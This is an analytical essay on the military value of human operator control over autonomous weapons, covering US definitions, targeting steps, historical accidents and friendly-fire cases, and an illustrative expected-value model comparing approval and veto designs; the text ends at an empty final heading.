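# The military value of operator control over autonomous weapons

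## What operator control over a weapon consists of

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person deciding on that particular attack. Armed forces have used a few such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to handle one by one, and software is now giving cheap drones the same ability. The forces that buy these weapons also want operator control, which means that a person sets what a weapon may attack, watches what it does, and can change or end the attack. This control requires time, trained people, and often a radio link that an enemy can jam, so how much to keep is a military question as well as a legal and moral one.

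### One strike, step by step

A first-person-view drone is a small aircraft that its pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. In Ukraine, attacking an armoured vehicle with one involves three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Each drone has a pilot. Someone else watches the sensor feeds and the signs of electronic warfare (jamming, deceiving or locating an enemy's radio and navigation signals), an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack.

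*JP 3-60* (2018), the US Department of Defense's doctrine for joint targeting, divides a strike of this kind into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the first step, a reconnaissance drone might detect a shape at the edge of a wood, and the staff must judge its value. They can keep looking, discard it, add it to the no-strike list, leave it for slower planning, or treat it as a target for immediate attack. If they had already planned a strike there, they can cancel it or divert the weapon to another target. To fix the target, they turn more sensors on it until they are confident of its identity and know its position accurately enough for the weapon. They also estimate how long it will stay exposed. They then track the target to keep it in view. A crew that loses the track will probably have to fix the target again, and may have to find it again.

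Most of the deciding happens in the "target" step. Staff check the vehicle against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are orders that say when, where and against whom force may be used. They choose a weapon, clear the airspace and estimate the harm to anything nearby, and someone with the authority approves or refuses the attack. This can take a long time. Before the drone can engage, the pilot has to receive and understand the order, which a radio failure can prevent. Identification continues during the approach, so a civilian car pulling up beside the vehicle can still change the decision. Afterwards someone checks whether the drone hit and makes a first estimate of the damage. After a confirmed miss, the commander may authorise another attack, depending on the target's priority and the weapons available.

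At each of these points, a person can step in or software can take over. The steps can also run together. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may go through the whole sequence by itself, with much shorter coordination and approval.

### Command and control

The commander in this strike has command, which is the authority to decide that an attack serves a purpose and to set its limits. The pilot has control, which is the means of directing the weapon and correcting it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June memorandum on AI in national security, lists authority, direction and control separately in its definition of the chain of command, where they pass through a succession of designated people.

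Control over a weapon is often divided among several people. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a squad entering a building to kill enemy fighters. A senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the mission, and each soldier decides in a fraction of a second whether to fire. In a planned air strike, lawyers, staff and commanders may have chosen the target long before the pilot takes off. When aircraft support ground troops, a controller on the ground may make the main decision.

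Authority over a weapon is separate from the technical means to control it. A general can have full authority over a missile in flight but no means of turning it, while a drone pilot with a perfect video link may have no authority to switch targets. Mission command, under which a superior states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to subordinates, distributes authority but doesn't give anyone the technical means to stop a weapon.

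### Before launch and after it

Preset control consists of limits that someone fixes before launch, such as the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of shots. Live control is whatever a person can still do after launch, and it needs a working link. Many weapons combine the two. The US directive on such weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires a system to complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of commander and operator, or else to break off or get more input from the operator. Of these two fallbacks, only breaking off still works under heavy jamming, because getting operator input requires a radio link.

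When an operator can control a strike in real time, the designer has to decide what the weapon does if the operator does nothing. In an approval design ("human in the loop"), the weapon strikes only if the operator approves. In a veto design ("human on the loop"), it strikes unless the operator vetoes the strike in time. The two may behave much alike when the operator is attentive and the communications link is good. If the operator is overloaded or cut off, the approval design lets a real target go, while the veto design may hit a wrong one.

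### Five weapons compared

| Weapon | What the operator decides | When | What a person can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The target and every correction of course | Throughout the flight | The whole attack until impact or weapon release, while the link works |
| Fire-and-forget missile | The target | Before launch | Nothing after launch |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The target, on the pilot's screen | In flight, before the last stretch | The attack up to the handover; after it, only if the link and the design allow |
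| Loitering munition that searches for its own target | The kind of target, the area and the time | Before launch | Nothing, unless it has a link and an abort command |
| Air-defence system in automatic mode | What it may fire at, and whether to switch it on | Before the attack, with supervision during it | Shots that the system has not yet fired |

A piloted drone gives its operator the most continuous control, but also the most fragile, because it depends on a communications link, which CSIS calls a tether. Jamming, terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut the link, and most drones then crash or drift off course.

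The operator of a fire-and-forget missile controls it almost entirely by setting up the shot. Some of these missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker switches on. The operator therefore has to time and aim the shot so that, as far as possible, the chosen target is the only one in the seeker's view at that moment. If another vehicle drives into view and the missile locks on to it, nobody can correct the mistake. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as effective control, because a trained operator understands how the missile will behave and what its limits are.

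In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that wants strict limits on autonomous weapons, proposed that human control must include a way to rapidly suspend or abort an attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that nobody could ever call back a thrown rock, and that people have only recently been able to retarget a projectile in flight. They are right about the history, so a weapon can be useful without recall. That leaves open how much recall is worth when engineers can provide it.

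Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon over the last stretch of its path, usually to a target that an operator has already chosen. Just Security's 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the Switchblade 600, an American munition, as an example. Operators largely flew the earlier versions themselves and handed control to the software only for the final dive, when it could pursue the chosen target even without a data link. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the signal.

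A loitering munition is an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. Some models select their own targets. The Israeli Harpy, in use since the early 1990s, detects and attacks radar transmitters, so the people who launch it know what kind of object it will hit but not which one. According to Just Security, the Russian V2U can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS regards the V2U as the closest anyone has come to true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, but holds that nobody has fielded it yet. It remains uncertain how independent the V2U is in practice.

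At least 30 countries had air-defence systems with an automatic mode when Horowitz and Scharre counted them in 2015. In this mode, the crew sets the rules of engagement, decides when to activate the system, and watches it so they can turn it off if the situation changes. They don't approve each shot at an incoming missile, because there may not be time.

### The official definitions

The Department of Defense classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised systems are autonomous systems designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. The 2012 version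 of the department's directive used the term "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 version drops "human", but that version also defines an operator as a person, so the change has little effect.

Under these definitions, the fire-and-forget missile and the drone with terminal guidance are semi-autonomous, the Harpy is arguably autonomous, and automatic air defence is operator-supervised. The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, so it probably excludes the simplest piloted attack drones.

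Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends largely on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank does not, so a drone ordered to destroy any tank of that model in a valley is autonomous even though a person chose the model and the valley. The distinction is less clear once targets move. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm would still count as semi-autonomous if it hunted for the tanks one by one.

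NSPM-11 adds two terms that apply to AI systems generally. Controllability is "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed". Steerability is the ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". A system can have one without much of the other. Engineers might make a munition steerable by training its recognition software to attack only radar vehicles, but nobody can monitor or correct it once it is out of radio range. The pilot of a crude drone corrects it constantly, though the drone has hardly any internal behaviour to shape.

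The software that matters for operator control may not be on the weapon. CSIS argues that programs which fuse sensor reports and assign targets to drones can themselves select and engage targets, and that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover them. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) argues that the standard definition is already too broad, since it covers missile interceptors, landmines and arguably even a chatbot that picks people to influence online. A UN expert group agreed in 2026 on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that largely follows the American one, and Lundgren and Wood consider that too broad as well. They may have the better case for regulation, but CSIS seems right to include the targeting software when judging how much control a crew has, because people who can stop each drone but can't tell why the software assigned it that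 target control only the end of the strike.

### Why "in the loop" says little

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the popular phrases to the US categories: semi-autonomous weapons have a human "in the loop", operator-supervised weapons have a human "on the loop", and fully autonomous weapons have a human "out of the loop". These categories do not rank weapons by how much control the operator has. Nobody can stop a fire-and-forget missile after launch, although it counts as "in the loop", while an air-defence crew "on the loop" can halt its system in the middle of an attack. "In the loop" means only that a person chose the target, however long ago, and whether or not anyone can still change the outcome.

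A person can fire every shot without making an informed choice. Horowitz and Scharre describe someone in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person has no idea what the weapon is firing at, and so has no basis for refusing. Relying on a machine for information does not by itself create this problem. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends wholly on sensors and computers, but knows something about the weapon, the likely targets and the wider situation, and can decline to fire.

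Operator control also depends on which step the person performs. Lundgren and Wood recommend describing autonomy function by function along the find-to-assess sequence, because a single label for the whole weapon hides too much. Software that follows a vehicle a soldier has already identified raises few worries. Software that finds the vehicle and hands it to a soldier for tracking raises more, even though a human is also in the loop, because the soldier relies on the software's identification of it.

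An observer cannot tell from the hardware alone whether a weapon is used autonomously or semi-autonomously. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out an entire mission alone. But in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive said that an operator must make the final call on each target. Design and operating procedure together thus reportedly make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous in service. The Turkish Kargu-2 may be the opposite case, a weapon presented as operator-controlled but used autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, states that a human operator carries out its precision strikes in full. A 2021 UN report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to the operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully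 autonomous there. STM disputes this.

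## What control gives a commander, and what its loss costs

A commander who cared only about winning would want human control over weapons, though lawyers and ethicists make most of the public arguments for it. An attack serves a larger aim, and the target that best serves that aim can change while a weapon is in the air.

### What control is good for

An attack can hit its target and still hurt the operation. In 2017 the coalition fighting the Islamic State bombed a bridge over the Euphrates. According to CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, the strike caused no civilian casualties but cut off Raqqa's water supply, because the bridge carried a main water pipeline. People chose that target, so control does not guarantee a good choice, but it gives somebody who knows about the pipeline a chance to propose a different target. Once a munition without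 a communications link is searching for any bridge in the area, nobody can pass that knowledge to it.

Commanders also hold back force for their own reasons. General Stanley McChrystal, who took over the international force in Afghanistan in 2009, saw that civilian deaths were undermining his mission. *Redefining Human Control* (CNA, 2018) describes how his planners began to consider placing snipers in key positions beforehand so that troops would need artillery and bombs less.

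Plans can also change while a weapon is in flight. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, notes that the Israeli Harpy can search for radars for more than two and a half hours. During that time, friendly troops might capture a radar site, or a commander might decide to spare an enemy radar because its signals reveal the position of the missiles beside it. It may be impossible to recall the Harpies already in the air, in which case they would continue with the old plan. Scharre compares them with a hypothetical drone that would search the same area but send a picture of each radar to a controller before firing, which takes little bandwidth. The controller could then remove or add targets during the flight.

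Calling off an attack can be worthwhile even in the last few seconds. On 17 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, two American F-15E fighters targeted a mobile early-warning radar in Serbia. One launched an AGM-130, which a crew member steers using the image from an infrared sensor in its nose. Headquarters had supplied the coordinates, but the crew could not find the radar on their screen. Twelve seconds before impact the picture cleared, and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. The tape later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar. Hitting the church would have gained NATO nothing and would probably have helped Serbian propaganda.

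Aborting that attack didn't save the weapon. An operator saves munitions by refusing a shot before launch, or by stopping a series of shots after the first one goes wrong. The HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar signals, flies for only about four and a half minutes, so a crew gains little by firing it without a known or likely radar to aim at. If one HARM heads for the wrong object, the crew can keep the others on the aircraft. A drone that fired several such missiles without an operator's approval might waste them all on the same wrong object, or on decoys.

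Control also helps troops avoid hitting their own side. The American C-RAM system shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds aimed at bases, often with friendly aircraft overhead. Its software tracks the incoming round, aims the weapon and marks out a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft, which it can do more precisely than a person. An operator then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to authorise the shot. Scharre regards this as close to ideal, because the software and the person are likely to miss different things.

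Finally, a military needs to be able to find out what happened in an attack. *AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018) describes how analysts studied several hundred incidents in Afghanistan to learn why international forces were killing civilians. They identified the main causes separately for airstrikes, checkpoints, artillery fire and vehicle movements. The command then changed its tactics and corrected a shortcoming that had remained through four earlier versions of its guidance. Some findings surprised people, such as that drones were more likely than crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties there. Studies like this depend on knowing what the attacker saw and why they fired, and a munition that destroys itself while out of radio contact leaves little evidence of either.

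### Why an undirected force is hard to combine with others

US Air Force doctrine, which Lewis quotes, lists planning, direction, prioritisation, synchronisation, integration and deconfliction (keeping units out of each other's way) among the functions of control. Most of these involve coordinating units with one another. Artillery has to stop before infantry enters the area it is shelling, and aircraft need to know which airspace is safe. If one unit can't receive new instructions, all the others have to plan around it.

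Scharre compares a weapon that its operators can no longer control to a "mad guard dog" that ignores commands, a comparison he takes from the arms-control researcher John Borrie. Such a weapon can cause serious trouble without attacking anything, because friendly troops have to keep out of its way until it runs out of fuel or ammunition. The effect is like that of an accidental minefield, but the area could be much wider.

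A battle at Nasiriyah in Iraq on 23 March 2003 shows how quickly a shared plan goes out of date, even with people at every post. Two companies of US Marines advanced to clear a bridge. C Company crossed it, while B Company got stuck in muddy alleys under heavy fire. Unaware of where C Company was, B Company called for air support. A-10 attack aircraft arrived. Their pilots were told that no friendly forces were north of the bridge, and they made at least eight attacks. When C Company tried to retreat across the bridge, B Company told the pilots not to let those forces back over. After about 20 minutes someone realised that this might be friendly fire, and the attacks stopped. US fire had killed at least 10 Marines, according to CNA. Autonomous weapons with the same wrong information and no link to an operator would have kept attacking until they ran out of ammunition or reached a preset limit.

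Communication often breaks down in military operations, but most breakdowns do no harm. Lewis attributes this to units continuing to talk and gradually settling their differences. A weapon that operates in radio silence has few chances for that kind of correction.

Commanders may also choose not to use such a weapon at all. In Iraq and Afghanistan, troops sometimes chose familiar weapons and surveillance aircraft over more capable ones, or did without. Lewis argues that commanders are unlikely to authorise a system whose effects they don't fully understand. Training before deployment helped with unfamiliar equipment and would probably help here too, but a means of stopping the weapon should also make a cautious commander more willing to launch it.

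### Does control improve performance?

In a 2019 paper on human control of AI systems, Boardman and Butcher make the general claim that effective human control improves performance as well as meeting legal and ethical obligations. The claim rests mainly on conceptual argument, not on trials of the same weapon with and without an operator. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) cites the paper for a definition of control as the capacity to make informed choices in time to influence a system, to get a desired result or reduce harm. Defining control this way makes the claim partly circular, since nobody would call control "effective" if it made the results worse.

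Afghanistan offers better evidence. From 2009 the international force made many decisions earlier in the targeting process, so that fewer had to be made under pressure. Planners gave more weight to the risk of civilian casualties, and they used surveillance aircraft for longer to learn what normal life in a place looked like, so that troops were less likely to mistake farmers for fighters. CNA found that civilian casualties fell over time, with no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in friendly casualties. In some contexts the missions became more effective.

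That comparison covered different periods of a changing war, so other causes may have contributed, and it involved soldiers and aircrew rather than autonomous weapons. It is still evidence that commanders can tighten control without losing effectiveness. It mostly supports control exercised early, through planning and preset limits, and provides little evidence about the value of a last-second veto.

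### Scharre's argument from operational risk

The case for being able to intervene after launch comes mainly from Scharre, who sets law and ethics aside. He grants that an autonomous weapon would work properly under most conditions and perhaps make fewer mistakes than people, but he is concerned about how much damage it could do when it fails.

An operator can keep effective control over an autonomous system by predicting its behaviour well enough to use it only where it will work, or by correcting it when it does something unintended. Scharre counts any loss of this control as a failure, whatever the cause. The risk then depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it does before someone intervenes or the system stops by itself. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) repeats the Pentagon's official aim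 of minimising both the probability and the consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements".

Scharre calls the second part damage potential. It depends on the weapon's power, the kind of target, the surroundings, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long it takes someone to correct it. He gives no formula, but the reasoning implies an upper limit. Suppose a faulty weapon attacks *r* times a minute and carries *M* shots, and a person needs *t* minutes to notice the fault and stop it. The number of wrong attacks is at most about *r* × *t*, or *M* if the ammunition runs out first. For example, a gun that fires at a new target every ten seconds can make about six wrong attacks if its crew needs a minute to notice the fault and stop it.

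An approval design keeps this number close to one. In a veto design the number depends on *t*, which may be very large if the crew isn't paying attention. Without a link, *t* is the rest of the mission.

Scharre applies the argument to four anti-radar weapons, two real and two hypothetical:

| Weapon | How far it can search | What a person approves | What one targeting fault can do |
|---|---|---|---|
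| HARM missile | A narrow view, for about four and a half minutes | Each launch, at a known or likely radar | Hit one wrong target, after which the crew can stop firing |
| Harpy loitering munition | A wide area, for more than two and a half hours | Each launch, into an area | Hit one wrong target per munition, including those already in the air |
| Radar-hunting drone with an approval design | A wide area | Each target | Waste one missile, after which the controller can stop |
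| Fully autonomous radar-hunting drone | Potentially thousands of miles, for 8 to 24 hours | The mission | Hit a wrong target with every missile on board |

All four could carry the same seeker and recognition software, and would then be equally likely to misidentify any given friendly radar they detected. The Harpy is more dangerous than the HARM because it has more time to encounter a friendly radar, and the autonomous drone is more dangerous still because it can repeat the error.

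The danger grows when an armed force owns many copies of the same weapon. Different people in the same situation tend to make different mistakes, and Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers along a front would all make the same one. But if a software flaw leads one drone to classify a friendly vehicle as an enemy, every drone with that software is likely to do so under the same conditions. The worst outcome is mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

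Even a weapon that rarely fails can cause many accidents in a large war. Scharre imagines one that testing shows has a 1 in 10,000 chance of fratricide per encounter, which many officials would consider safe. Encounters with friendly forces in a large war can run into the millions. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board judged that they did for the Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003. With that many encounters, Scharre's weapon could attack friendly forces hundreds of times.

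A person in the loop must approve each attack, which creates a break between attacks, much as a circuit breaker halts trading when share prices fall too fast. The person can prevent further attacks by noticing that something has gone wrong and withholding the next approval, even if they are no better than the software at recognising targets. Scharre doesn't claim that this prevents the first mistake.

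### How control fails

Some failures are plain malfunctions. Studies that Scharre cites put the software industry's average at 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, though rigorous testing has cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. Even at those lower rates, the F-35 fighter's software, which has more than 20 million lines, would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but nobody would know in advance which ones were harmful. NASA eliminated the errors in its space shuttle software by having teams of engineers check about 500,000 lines, but Scharre considers that method unfeasible for much larger programs.

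Other failures come from conditions that nobody tested. On the first deployment of F-22 fighters to the Pacific, all the onboard computers in eight aircraft failed when they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed how the crossing would affect the software.

Machine learning makes such surprises harder to anticipate, because engineers train the software on examples instead of writing out its rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argued in April 2026 that engineers could trace the failures of older systems such as Patriot and Aegis, but that a trained model in a new environment can give wrong answers with high confidence and no warning. A model trained on overhead images of Houston would perform poorly on images of Russia or Germany. An army that trains its software in one theatre and fights in another may discover the weakness in combat.

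In war, an enemy is also looking for these flaws. Hackers might disable a weapon or turn it on its owners. In 2015 two hackers showed that they could remotely take over the brakes, steering and transmission of certain cars on the road. One possible defence is to give a weapon no radio link. Scharre thinks the drawbacks outweigh the protection, since malicious software can still get in during maintenance, and the owner loses any chance to retake control or assign a new task. The crew of a ship's automatic defences can physically disable them, but a crew that supervises a weapon from a distance has to do it through software. The same intrusion that makes the weapon fail might therefore also stop the crew from shutting it down.

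An enemy can deceive a weapon without breaking into it. False signals may mislead its sensors, and anyone who learns how it reacts can provoke the wrong reaction. Software can also make errors that no person would. In an experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, which Scharre cites, image-recognition networks labelled images as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, though the images looked to people like static or wavy lines. People are easy to fool in other ways, but they can question an instruction that makes no sense. A soldier given his own base's coordinates as a target will probably assume someone has made a mistake.

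### Human crews fail too

CNA's *Redefining Human Control* is largely a reply to the idea that a person at the trigger solves these problems. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, fratricide accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17 per cent. In Afghanistan, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible.

In individual cases, human control has failed to prevent mistaken attacks. Near Basra in March 2003, two A-10 pilots saw something orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was a panel marking friendly vehicles. Their controller told them that friendly forces were well clear of the area. The pilots then decided that the orange objects were rockets, as they had expected to find, and attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four. In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010, a drone crew watched two vehicles, later joined by a third,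 for about three and a half hours. Imagery analysts told the crew that children were present, but the ground troops responsible for deciding on the strike never heard this. Helicopters attacked the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

These cases show that human decisions can be wrong, but the attacks ended when someone recognised the error. The A-10 pilots saw red smoke, a signal to cease fire, and received a radio message from the British unit. The helicopter pilots stopped when they noticed people in the bright clothing that Afghan women often wear. Scharre acknowledges that people make mistakes and that autonomous weapons might make fewer, but his claim is about how far a mistake can spread. CNA's casualty figures don't refute it, because a weapon could have a better average record than human crews and still cause the worst losses of the war in a single day.

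Preset limits are a better answer, and they follow from Scharre's reasoning. A munition with one warhead, a few minutes of fuel and a small search area can do only limited harm, however bad its software. Lewis adds that planners can restrict a weapon to environments that suit it. Software that easily tells a hypersonic missile from an airliner may be unable to tell an insurgent from a villager who carries a gun for protection.

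Such limits usually apply to each weapon separately. If a brigade launches 200 single-shot munitions with the same flaw into the same valley, they could still hit 200 wrong targets. To reduce that total, the commander would have to launch them in batches and check the results of the first batch, or use weapons with different software. Preset limits also require someone to predict where friendly troops will be, which can be difficult. At Nasiriyah, two companies advancing on the same bridge lost track of each other.

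In CNA's other 2018 report, *AI and Autonomy in War*, Lewis concludes that the real risk of outcomes such as civilian casualties and fratricide is low. This does not contradict Scharre outright, because the conclusion covers only certain common concerns: that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for them, and that they cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Lewis reasons that general AI was a distant prospect and that weapons operate within a larger process of planning, rules and oversight. The first premise is much weaker in 2026 than it was in 2018.

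The same report also describes "serious and immediate risks" from military AI, including fratricide and attacks on civilians. One problem Lewis says armed forces need to address is the lack of a human operator to override the system when its data conflict or point to something false. Lewis and Scharre largely agree on the danger, but Lewis puts more trust in the rest of the targeting process to contain it. Neither had much direct evidence, so both reasoned from the record of other military systems. Lewis noted in 2018 that no system had yet met the conditions for the Pentagon's senior-level review of autonomous weapons.

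### Where accidents begin

Scharre's pessimism about testing comes from "normal accident" theory, which Charles Perrow developed from disasters such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure sets off the next before anyone can react.

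At Three Mile Island, moisture from a leaking seal shut off two water pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag for an unrelated system covered the light that would have revealed it. The reactor shut itself down as designed but kept producing heat. A pressure-release valve then opened and failed to close, and its indicator light failed as well. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. Each fault was ordinary and preventable, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

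The theory implies that better engineering can make weapons accidents rarer but cannot eliminate them, so someone should keep the means to limit the damage. A rival school points to "high reliability organisations", which run dangerous systems with very few accidents because they train hard, defer to experienced operators and study their near misses. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and according to 2003 testimony that Scharre quotes, it had not lost any submarine certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could apply the same discipline to every autonomous weapon.

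Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that both schools concentrate too much on what happens after a system enters service. Contractors and procurement officials make most of the decisions that affect safety, and they make them years earlier. The Pentagon has typically bought software through a "waterfall" process in which officials fix the requirements, the contractor designs and builds the system, and its operators have little say until the final tests. By then, fundamental changes are too expensive. Operators end up with confusing displays, developers miss problems that users would have spotted, and known faults remain.

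One of Ding's main cases is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had accurate data showing that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so during the fight operators had to compare readings from different moments in their heads, on paper or on a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had pushed in the 1970s for the display to include that rate. The Pentagon's 153-page investigation report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

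The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, and ten sailors died. Its navigation system let crew members take charge of the steering from different stations, and they became confused about which station controlled which propeller. Crews had regularly disabled the touch screens to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The designers had not consulted the Navy's specialists in how people use equipment. The case is awkward for designers of operator control because letting the crew take control from more places made the ship harder to control.

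Ding's explanation fits these accidents better than normal accident theory does, because people knew about many of the faults or could have found them by asking the crews. It fits others less well. Ding concedes that normal accident theory best fits the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, in which several radars working close together produced a false missile track that would have been hard to discover during development. All the cases are American, and Ding does not compare accident rates. If most US military software was built with a waterfall process, almost any accident one picks will involve software built that way.

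The two theories lead to different precautions. Normal accident theory favours slack between attacks and a way to stop the weapon, because some failures will surprise everyone. Ding's work favours involving operators from the start, partly because a stop button is of little use to a crew whose display hides the problem. A commander would want both. A task group on human control of military AI, whose conclusions GovConExec reports, likewise treats control as needing continuous attention rather than as a single feature.

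Ding gives one positive example, the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The US Air Force scheduled the flights with software from Kessel Run, its in-house developer, which had built the program through repeated trials with users. When the surge in traffic overloaded the software, the team made several fixes in 12 hours, using feedback from the staff running the operation. The airlift brought out more than 120,000 people. But this was planning software in a single 17-day operation, so it is weak evidence about how the same approach would work for a weapon.

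## When a human check is worth its cost

A person who has to approve each strike will stop some bad attacks but also refuse some good ones, and other targets will escape while the weapon waits for an answer. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how often each of these happens and how much each one matters. The small model below shows which quantities affect the answer and in which direction, but its numbers are invented, so it can't be used to decide what any real weapon should do.

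*Human versus automation in responding to failures* sets out a similar test for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect a fault. It uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The inputs are how often each detector misses a fault or raises a false alarm, the value of right and wrong decisions, and how likely a fault is to begin with. A strike decision has much the same structure, except that the person's answer may also arrive too late.

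### A model of one strike

Suppose a drone's software has classified an object as a target, and the object is a valid target with probability *p*. Hitting a valid target has value *V*, and hitting a wrong one causes a loss of *L*. An operator who looks at the object approves a valid target with probability *h* and a wrong one with probability *f*. The operator's answer reaches the weapon in time with probability *s*, which is lower when the link is unreliable, the operator is busy or the target may soon drive into woods.

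With no check, the weapon strikes every such object, and each strike is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. In an approval design it strikes only after a timely yes, so the average is *s*[*phV* − (1 − *p*)*fL*]. Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from adding the check:

(1 − *p*)*L*(1 − *sf*) − *pV*(1 − *sh*)

The first half of this expression is the harm that the check prevents. The second half is the value of the good strikes lost because the operator refuses them or the answer comes too late.

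Let *p* = 0.9, *V* = 1, *L* = 5, *h* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.2. One object in ten is wrong, hitting a wrong object does five times as much harm as hitting a right one does good, and the operator catches four wrong objects in five. If answers arrive in time nine times out of ten (*s* = 0.9), the check prevents 0.41 of harm and loses 0.13 in missed strikes, for a gain of about 0.28 per object. If the operator's judgement stays the same but *s* falls to 0.3, the check prevents slightly more harm, 0.47, because the weapon seldom fires. However, it loses 0.64 in missed strikes, which leaves the army worse off by about 0.17 per object. The break-even point is near *s* = 0.53.

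In a veto design, a late answer has no effect, because the weapon strikes anyway. The check matters only when the answer arrives in time, so its gain over no check is:

*s*[(1 − *p*)*L*(1 − *f*) − *pV*(1 − *h*)]

With the same numbers, the gain is about 0.32 at *s* = 0.9 and 0.11 at *s* = 0.3. A failing link shrinks the gain towards zero but cannot turn it into a loss. The veto causes a net loss only if the operator's mistaken refusals lose more than the correct ones save.

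### Choosing between approval and veto

The two designs differ only when no answer arrives in time. The approval design then holds fire, and the veto design strikes. The approval design's advantage is therefore (1 − *s*)[(1 − *p*)*L* − *pV*], which is positive only if (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *pV*, meaning that an unsupervised strike would do more harm than good on average.

This condition depends on whether the commander would want the weapon to fire unsupervised, not on the operator's skill. In the drone example, the average unsupervised strike does 0.9 of good and 0.5 of harm, so the veto design is better whenever some answers are late. Approval would be better only if each wrong strike caused a loss of more than 9, instead of 5.

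Air defence shows how far the answer can move for a single weapon. Suppose a battery protects something valuable, so that stopping a real missile is worth 20, and the attack is so fast that only half the crew's answers arrive in time. The crew is as good as the drone operator (*h* = 0.95, *f* = 0.2). In wartime 99 per cent of the objects are real missiles, and a mistaken shot costs 5. In a peacetime crisis only half of them are real attackers, and a mistaken shot, perhaps at an airliner, costs 100. The average value per object is:

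| Situation | No check | Approval design | Veto design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime (*p* = 0.99, *L* = 5) | +19.75 | +9.40 | +19.28 |
| Peacetime crisis (*p* = 0.5, *L* = 100) | −40.00 | −0.25 | −20.25 |

In wartime the approval design lets through more than half of the missiles, mostly because the crew runs out of time. The veto design does much better, but it is still slightly worse than no check. Wrong targets are so rare that vetoing them prevents less harm than the crew causes by occasionally refusing to shoot at a real missile. The veto would be better than no check only if the crew recognised more than about 99.8 per cent of real missiles.

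In the crisis, the approval design's value per object is 20 higher than the veto design's and almost 40 higher than with no check. But it is still just below zero, so this crew would do slightly better to switch the battery off. Being better than no check is not enough when an unchecked weapon would be a disaster. If the crew halved its rate of mistaken approvals, to one in ten, the approval design's value would rise to +2.25. A commander in a crisis therefore needs people who can tell an airliner from an attacker, as well as a rule that they must approve each shot.

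### An operator who approves everything

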